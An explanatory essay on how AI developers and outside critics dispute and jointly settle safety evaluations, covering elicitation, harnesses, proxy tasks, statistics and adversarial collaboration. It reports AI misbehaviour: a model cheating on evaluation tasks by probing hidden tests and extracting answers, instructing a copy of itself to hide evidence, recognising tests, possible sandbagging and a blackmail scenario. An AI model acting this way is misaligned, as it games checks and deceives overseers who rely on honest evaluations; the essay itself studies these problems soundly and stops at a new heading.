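# How AI developers and their critics agree on disputed safety tests

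## What does it mean to settle a disputed safety test jointly?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, behaves harmfully, or has adequate safeguards. The companies that develop the most capable systems run some of these tests themselves and invite outside organisations to run others. Scientists, campaigners and government testers often object to how a company designed a test, scored it or interpreted the result. Settling such a dispute jointly means that the company and its critics work through the objections together and agree on an outcome. That outcome may be a new test design, a written account of their remaining disagreements, or a commitment about what each will do once the result is known.

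The objections matter because companies act on test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find, test again and decide whether to release it. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the public. If it lies or does things nobody asked for, the developer may postpone the release. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A threshold is the result at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. OpenAI said in its safety overview that it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated the model more strictly during development, and added an evaluation that can block internal use. A weaker test could have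 placed the same model below the threshold, and OpenAI would not have been due to take those measures.

### The parts of a test that people can dispute

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure, a question that resembles those in real tests. Letting novices attempt the procedure would be unsafe, so the developer picks a proxy task, a harmless procedure that requires similar handling skills. It recruits 60 people with no laboratory training and gives each of them five days at the bench. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only an internet search. Graders count a participant as successful if they complete at least eight of the ten steps on a checklist. The developer announces that it will add safeguards before release if the model group's success rate is at least 15 percentage points higher than the search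 group's. Nine of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with six of the 30 without it. The gap is 10 points, and the developer concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help.

Specialists call this a human uplift study, where uplift means what people gain from the model over the tools they already had. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such studies to learn what level of ability should cause concern. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the institute also warned that these studies take a long time and need very careful design.

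A critic could start by questioning which claim the test supports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three claims that an evaluation can support: that a model has an ability when testers try hard to bring it out, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. If the novices used the model with its normal refusals switched on, the developer mostly tested the refusals and learned little about how much the model could teach someone who had bypassed them.

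The tasks are open to challenge because the harmless procedure may leave out the step where untrained people usually fail. The test would then show no advantage for a model that coached people well through that step. UK AISI accepts proxies where direct testing would be dangerous, provided evaluators gather evidence for the proxies and work with experts in the field.

The model version also matters, because the developer may have tested a snapshot from six weeks before release and then kept training it, perhaps on biology papers. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier, similar models to gain time, but it calls the definition of "similar" an open scientific question.

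Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the invented test, the novices typed into a plain chat window, with no coaching and no way to show the model a photograph of the bench, whereas a determined person would have arranged a better setup. These choices can greatly affect the results. In a test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites, UK AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Developers do not always justify how much effort they put into elicitation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside reviewers gave one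 company's safety framework half marks on this point because it listed elicitation techniques without showing that they matched what real attackers would try.

Too much tuning also distorts a result. If testers refine their prompts on the questions they later report, the score comes out too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from government bodies in ten jurisdictions. It tells evaluators to refine prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most consequential mistakes in elicitation.

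The scoring rule in the invented test counts only people who finished eight steps. If the model group finished seven on average and the search group four, the pass mark would hide a large difference. AISI favours partial credit because it lets evaluators see how close a model is to a threshold. Scoring disputes can also change real results substantially. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

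A critic would ask why the threshold is 15 points, since even five might be too many if a single success could kill many people. They would also ask whether the developer chose the figure before or after seeing any data, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires companies to disclose. The standard describes the strongest thresholds as those that "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability with high confidence. A model's failure can rule out an ability if the test was very easy, but not if it was hard.

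The conclusion still has to be settled. With 30 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 points in favour of the search group to about 32 points in favour of the model group. The data are consistent with a useless model and with one that helps by more than twice the developer's 15-point threshold. It is therefore fair to conclude "We did not detect a 15-point gap", but not "The model gives no meaningful help". The developer would need about 140 people in each group to narrow the interval to 10 points either side.

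Critics also attack tests for making models look too dangerous. In July 2025 researchers at UK AISI criticised evaluations of "scheming", meaning secret misbehaviour by a model, for lacking control conditions and for exaggerated interpretation. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts the best-known case, in which researchers at the developer Anthropic built a fictional scenario and closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. They defended the study by saying that an extreme demonstration helps people see what the risk looks like. Both sides could accept all of the study's data and still disagree about what it meant.

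### The parties

Developers know the most about the model, including how they trained it, how it did in internal tests, and which prompts get the best results. They want evidence that customers and governments will believe, in time for the planned release and without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers, which require the testers to submit research publications for OpenAI's written approval.

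Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its tests, though a few are starting to work inside companies as embedded evaluators. One of them, SecureBio, is a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk. It asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters, insists on control of its methods and its public write-up, and refuses funding that depends on its findings. It also keeps some tasks private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

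Evaluators mostly lack bargaining power. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, but gave it four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to NPR. The invented test, with five days of lab work for each participant, would not have fitted into those four days.

Academic and campaigning critics usually have to work from whatever the company or evaluator publishes, which can lack detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out information such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Academics tend to want better methods. Campaigners often want testing to be independent of the companies. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*,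 Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Some critics want laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change the balance of power. A critic who wants a mandate may see little to gain from a private compromise that makes one look unnecessary.

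Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies and have no regulatory power. They can draw on national security knowledge that the other parties lack. UK AISI wants safeguard-free versions of the model, technical discussions with the developer's staff, and guarantees that the developer will not log its tests. Like SecureBio, it prefers not to reveal its full method.

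Regulators that can compel a company to act, such as the European Commission, need tests that are valid across many companies, but they may not have the specialists to write them. For chemical and biological risks, the Commission has hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will supply existing biological evaluations and develop new ones over three years.

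### Who decides

Ways of settling a dispute differ most in who makes the final decision, and therefore in what happens when the parties fail to agree.

At one end, the developer decides after hearing comments. When OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain them into something dangerous. Over several weeks, outside assessors examined the method and results and made recommendations. OpenAI later said that it changed its procedure in response to some, recorded which it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Under this arrangement, if a critic of the invented test asked for 140 people per group, the developer could reply that it had money for only 60 in total, publish the reply, and go ahead.

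When the two sides negotiate, neither can impose a joint test, so each must offer something. The developer might pay for more participants if the critic accepts a harmless procedure as a fair proxy. Adversarial collaboration is a strict form of this, in which opponents design a study together and interpret its possible results before they see the data. If talks fail, the developer can usually still run its own test, so a critic with no access to the model negotiates from a weak position.

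A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. In the laboratory example, the mediator might learn in private conversations that the critic cares far more about the missing step than about the number of participants, and that the developer could add the step cheaply. An adjudicator decides the disputed question. A panel of three biologists and a statistician could hear both sides on the threshold and set it at eight points, either as a recommendation or as a ruling the parties had agreed to follow. Formal mediation and adjudication come mostly from other fields, and for AI safety tests they are still largely proposals.

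### Audits, red-teaming and consultation

In an ordinary audit, an auditor checks a company against an existing standard and signs the opinion alone. An auditor of the invented test could confirm that the developer recruited 60 people and counted the successes correctly without assessing whether 15 points was the right threshold. In many AI tests, the parties disagree about the threshold itself. UK AISI judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

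Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. A successful attack shows a fault without anyone having to agree on the test, as when AISI's red team found a single line of attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Failure is harder to interpret. If a red team spends a week on a model and finds nothing, the developer will be reassured and the critic will say that a month would have exposed a fault, unless they agreed beforehand how much effort was enough.

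In a public consultation, the body that asks for views still makes the decision. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on an outline for an AI testing standard. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, requested separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. NIST could write its next draft without the Forum's consent, and the Forum did not have to accept the result. The gpt-oss review came closer to joint settlement because named assessors saw the evidence and OpenAI answered their recommendations.

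### What the parties can end up with

The fullest settlement is a test design that the parties agree on and write down before testing begins, which researchers call preregistration. The design cannot specify everything in advance, because testers do not know which prompts work until they have the model. AISI's preregistrations cover the tasks, scoring, comparison groups and rules for elicitation, but leave the final prompts open. The two sides in the laboratory dispute could similarly agree on how many hours of coaching each novice gets without scripting what the novice types.

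If a developer and a critic cannot agree on a test design, they can still write a joint record of their disagreement. Both might sign a statement that the gap was 10 points and the interval was wide, that they disagree about whether the proxy task covers the hardest step, and that a trial of that step alone would change the critic's mind. The international network of government testers did something similar among colleagues when it published its agreed practices together with the questions its members had left open (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*).

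The parties can also agree in advance on what each will do after the result, even if both think the test is imperfect. If the whole confidence interval falls below 15 points, the critic will say publicly that the test found no dangerous help. If the whole interval lies above 15, the developer will hold the model back until it has added safeguards. With 140 people per group and a gap of 10 points, the interval would run from about zero to 20 and neither commitment would apply, so they also need to agree on who pays for more participants and whether the model may go on sale in the meantime.

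## Why do competent people disagree about how to test a model?

Commercial interest explains some disputes over safety tests, but competent people with nothing to gain also disagree, often because they have no independent way to check the test. A cook who doubts a thermometer can put it in boiling water, because she knows what it should read. A developer whose test finds no dangerous ability usually has no known result to check the test against.

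### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem after watching physicists argue about gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day with a large aluminium bar fitted with sensors. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his opponents criticised five of them, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's slides on Collins's account.

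More experiments could not easily settle the matter. To know what a good detector should register, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains that the only reliable sign of a well-performed experiment is that it gives the right result. When the right result is in question, people can argue endlessly about whose experiment was good. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. In practice, each side judges a test by whether it gives the result they expect.

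Physicists can check an instrument by calibrating it, which means seeing whether it reproduces something already known. For example, they can trust a new spectrometer more once it has shown the familiar pattern of light from hydrogen (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experiment in Physics*, 1998). *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) recounts A. Franklin's argument, against Collins, that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it.

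Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending electrical pulses into them, and they persuaded Weber to do the same with his. The results seemed to show that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. But one researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar. Collins concluded that calibration can end an argument only when people agree to accept the substitute signal. Calibration is still useful, since a detector that missed the pulses would have been plainly bad. But AI evaluators face the same difficulty whenever they use a proxy task, because the parties have to agree on how well it resembles the real thing.

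Physicists also had more time. Collins dates the start of the search for gravitational waves to the 1960s, and the detection that convinced almost everyone came in September 2015. AI developers want an answer within weeks about a model they may replace within months.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a failed attempt at a dangerous task can count as evidence of safety. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, name three assumptions for a model that already exists:

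- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- Anyone or anything able to do the dangerous task would also be able to do the proxy task.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

They add seven assumptions for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop and that evaluators can forecast accurately.

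Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend the first three assumptions when the concern is people misusing a model, because evaluators can test with more than a malicious user would have, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to defend the assumptions when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

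They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justification inadequate. They also believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so this rule could stop a lot of work immediately, and developers have an obvious reason to oppose it. People who reject the rule can still use the list to find out which assumption they disagree about. But the list has no entry for scoring, which caused one of the largest recent disagreements over a single model.

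### Scoring: how good is a model that cheats?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. The suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

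METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half when reviewers excluded such successes, and the choice of how to count them affected Sol's estimate far more.

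| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer noted that, under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

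There is a reasonable argument for each rule. The argument for counting cheating as failure is that the time horizon is meant to measure how much software work a model can do, and a model that copies the answer has not done the work. But the model may have been able to do the work and cheated because that was easier, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. Someone who fears that a model will escape its operators' control could argue for counting cheating as success, since getting round restrictions is the ability they worry about. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

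METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible use of the remaining evidence, but a critic could object that relying on the trend means assuming the new model continues the pattern of the old ones. A critic could also cite Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had a track record of accurate forecasts from such tests.

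METR believes the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore use the same scoring rule and get different horizons because one stated the prohibitions more clearly.

### Harness: one model, 62.7% or 99.9%

The clearest figures on the effect of a harness come from ARC-AGI-3, a capability test rather than a safety evaluation. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, deliberately used the same plain harness for every company's model.

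OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

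In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for a newer model under two harnesses on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Those scores came at different reasoning settings, but with reasoning at its maximum in both harnesses, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

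ARC Prize defended its Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and said that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It accepted that people might also want to know how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now reports both scores and labels the conditions, but people sometimes repeat the scores without the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* described how Astra's 99.9% was widely repeated beside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

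If the test measured a dangerous ability, the developer could not just report both scores, because it would have to choose one to compare with its threshold. The score from the stronger harness would usually be the better choice. Barnett and Thiergart's third assumption is that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, and a harness that discards the model's plans does not do that. The developer's incentives would also change. A stronger harness helps attract customers when it raises a score on a puzzle benchmark, but on a hacking test it could push the model over a threshold and delay a release.

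### Proxy tasks: a laboratory trial with 153 novices

The invented laboratory test in the previous section has a real counterpart. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous requests.

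The participants attempted five tasks that stood in for reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

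Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given their model) from 0.74 to 2.62.

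A developer can fairly point out that the registered outcome showed no benefit, even though the models had no classifiers and the participants had eight weeks. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A critic can answer that the trial had little chance of finding a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time. The critic can add that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

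The two could also argue about whether the proxy was too easy or too hard. It was easier than the dangerous task because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and because the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. But participants worked alone and many used the models poorly, with 40% of the AI group never uploading an image. A determined group might organise itself better. Barnett and Thiergart judge a proxy by asking whether someone could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. If a real attacker could get around a difficult step, a novice's failure at that step is weak evidence of safety.

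Hong and colleagues warned against using the trial's result as a worst-case estimate, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence about what a skilled user could do with a 2026 model.

An agreed threshold would have settled part of this argument. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, they should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. The paper gives a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. Hong's upper limit is 2.62, so a developer and a critic who had agreed on fivefold could have accepted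 the result as reassuring for these tasks and models. If they had agreed on twofold, the result would have left the question open. The interval for the registered outcome has the same upper limit, so this conclusion does not depend on the unplanned analysis.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose checking proxies by measuring how similar tasks are to one another and showing that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest, as an example, that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other task. A critic may find that too weak, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can run the final check on the dangerous task itself.

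### Inference: what follows from finding nothing?

People can agree on what a test found and still disagree about what it implies. In 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. According to METR's summary, Anthropic said it had looked for dangerous goals through simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring and external testing, and had found no evidence of them. Anthropic also claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment.

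The argument depends heavily on the second claim, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the assessment would have found something. METR (2026) reviewed the report, and its main disagreement was about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning the chance that it would detect bad goals if they were there. METR was concerned about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Such a model could pass every test and still behave badly at other times.

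METR did not claim to have found hidden goals, and its objection would apply equally to a perfectly safe model. A reviewer can also object to evidence and still accept the conclusion. In a separate review, METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used but agreed, based on other evidence, with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research.

The difficulty grows as models behave better. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would presumably detect worse. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such signs, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It had specific reasons for this concern, though a developer might object that it treats success as grounds for suspicion. The incidents OpenAI shared included some in which Sol tried to instruct another copy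 of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR had seen Sol reason about the test environment. METR also said that deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide, would help to tell an improved model from a secretive one.

This is the experimenter's regress in a severe form. To learn whether an assessment catches models that hide their goals, evaluators need a model that they know is hiding its goals. They could train one. Gravitational-wave physicists did something similar when they secretly inserted fake signals into their detectors to see how the analysts would respond. Collins followed two of these exercises and found that the analysts still had to agree on assumptions that no calculation could prove. A critic of an AI assessment could likewise argue that a hidden goal is easier to find if researchers trained it into the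 model than if it developed by itself.

### How far can one result bring two people together?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much disagreement a test can remove. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a critic thinks the chance is 30%. They agree that the test will detect the ability 60% of the time if it is present and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it is not.

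It is easiest to imagine 1,000 models like this one. On the developer's view, 20 have the ability. The test misses eight of them and correctly clears 931 of the other 980. A negative result therefore means that the model is one of 939, of which eight are dangerous, or about 0.9%. On the critic's view, 300 have the ability. The test misses 120 and correctly clears 665, so a negative result leaves a probability of 120 in 785, or about 15%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

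probability after a negative result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| Who, and the detection rate they assume | Before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 60% | 2% | 0.9% | 20% |
| Critic, 60% | 30% | 15% | 84% |
| Critic, 30% | 30% | 24% | 72% |

After a negative result, the critic still thinks the danger is about 18 times as likely as the developer does, though neither has made a mistake. Their initial estimates were far apart, and a test that misses 40% of dangerous models cannot bring them close. If the critic believes that poor elicitation has cut the detection rate to 30%, the negative result lowers the critic's estimate of the danger only from 30% to 24%.

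However, both the developer and the critic can revise their opinion of the test after seeing the result. After a negative result, the critic can decide that the evaluators did not try hard enough, which raises the critic's estimate from 15% to 24%. After a positive result, the developer can decide that the false-alarm rate was really 20%, which lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to about 6%.

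Developers and critics may disagree in good faith. Suppose that before the test both think its false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After a positive result, the developer should be 77% confident that the rate is 20%, because the developer thought the model was unlikely to be dangerous. The critic should be only 60% confident of that. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they now hold different opinions of the test, and each opinion favours what its holder already believed.

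The developer and the critic need to agree on how to elicit the model's abilities before they see the result, when neither knows which choices will favor their side. They would have to settle which version of the model to test, which harness to use, how many hours of prompting and what further training to allow, and how to count an attempt in which the model cheats. They should also try the method on a model known to have a similar ability, to estimate how often it detects that ability. Adversarial collaboration makes such agreements part of the study's design.

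They can use the same arithmetic to decide whether the test is worth running. If the critic will accept a release only when the probability of danger is below 10%, a negative result from a test with a 60% detection rate cannot be enough. The detection rate would have to be about 76%. The critic can say so at the start, and the developer can then decide whether to improve the elicitation or add the safeguards without waiting for the test.

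## How does adversarial collaboration get opponents to agree on a test in advance?

In adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and say in advance what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual academic quarrel, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies, the first answers the reply, and both keep their opinions.

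### The procedure

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out a protocol of eight suggestions that they had revised after trying the method themselves. The invented laboratory test from the first section shows how the protocol would work for an AI model. In that example, a critic could object that the harmless procedure left out the hardest step.

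The developer and the critic first state their disagreement in words that both accept. The developer would never sign a statement that the test is unfair, so they settle on the narrower question of whether the model helps novices with the missing step.

They then look for a result they predict differently. The critic expects people with the model to succeed at that step at least 25 percentage points more often than people with a search engine. The developer expects a gap of less than 5 points, because it thinks the step depends on hands-on practice. If both had expected 15 points, no result could have favoured either side.

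Next they choose an arbiter, a colleague whom both trust, to coordinate the study, collect the data and rule on disagreements about how to run it. The opponents remain free to draw their own conclusions. Together they fix the design and the analysis, including which version of the model to use, how long each person gets, what counts as success and how to calculate the gap. If the developer relies on unpublished results that the critic doubts, Mellers and colleagues would have them repeat that work as part of the first study.

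Before the first novice enters the laboratory, each side writes down what it will conclude from every possible result, especially those it does not expect. The arbiter keeps the record, so that nobody can misremember it later. With 140 people in each group the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the two might agree on this:

| Gap on the missing step | What the developer will accept | What the critic will accept |
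|---|---|---|
| Below 5 points | The original test was adequate on this point | The missing step was not hiding a large benefit |
| 5 to 20 points | Future tests should include the step | The benefit is smaller than predicted, and its size needs another trial |
| Above 20 points | The original test understated the help, and the model needs safeguards | The objection was right, and the safeguards answer it |

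Mellers and colleagues tell opponents to assume that the first study will be inconclusive and to let each side propose one more. People who dislike a result often think of ways to improve the experiment, and the extra study lets them test those ideas.

The opponents and the arbiter then write one article together. The arbiter can draft the results and the agreed conclusions, and the opponents add separate comments of a length fixed in advance. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one opponent if the other stops cooperating. A developer that reserves the right to approve its testers' publications, as OpenAI does, would find it hard to accept the arbiter's power to publish without it.

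### A hidden difference between two laboratories

In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who studied how goals affect people's work, had evidence for opposite claims. Latham argued that helping to set a goal made little difference to people's commitment or performance, while Erez argued that it improved both. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how they systematically reviewed each other's studies and then designed experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator.

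In 1988 the three researchers reported four experiments on differences between the two laboratories' procedures. The difference that mattered most was how the experimenter had assigned the goal. Latham's team had given people a reason for it, while Erez's had curtly told them what to do. People assigned a goal with a reason did about as well as those who had helped set their own, and people given no reason did worse.

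Latham and Erez were therefore both right about their own experiments. AI evaluators could easily have a similar dispute, since METR suspects that the exact wording of a task affects how often a model cheats. Two teams that get different scores for the same model should compare prompts before they argue about what the model can do.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman did not know about this work when they presented adversarial collaboration as a new method. After Locke told them about it, they acknowledged it in an *Erratum* (2001).

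### The Linda problem

Their own dispute was about a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. It is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had argued that people make it because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

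Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was leading people to give a higher number for "bank tellers and feminists" than for "bank tellers". "Friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other, and anyone who read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way would be right to give the higher number. He predicted that the effect would disappear with the more awkward phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman accepted this phrase as a fair test but predicted that the effect would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists". Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data.

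Each group of participants saw a different description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. In some versions, they also judged unrelated filler items, such as "high school teachers". An asterisk marks an average significantly higher than the average for bank tellers, which indicates a conjunction effect.

| Description | Experiment 1, one filler | Experiment 2, no fillers | Experiment 3, five fillers |
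|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment, with an average of 108 people per group, contradicted Hertwig's prediction for "and are" and both men's predictions for "who are". Hertwig removed the filler in his extra experiment, and his prediction then held. Kahneman wrote that this completely surprised him. He suspected that a filler encouraged people to compare descriptions instead of analysing the wording, so he added five fillers in his own extra experiment, and the effect with "and are" returned.

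None of the three had expected this pattern, and the opponents interpreted it differently. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig replied that the ambiguity of "and" explained the second experiment well. He also noticed that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

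Hertwig also accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people do not judge by resemblance. Two decades later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. Kahneman was probably closer to the truth about Linda, but the original collaboration had not established this.

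Mellers and colleagues would count a collaboration as a success even if the opponents still disagreed, as long as it produced surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. This is a sensible standard for psychologists, who can keep experimenting for years. But a developer and a critic could meet it and still not know whether a model due out next month needs more safeguards.

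### Two theories of consciousness

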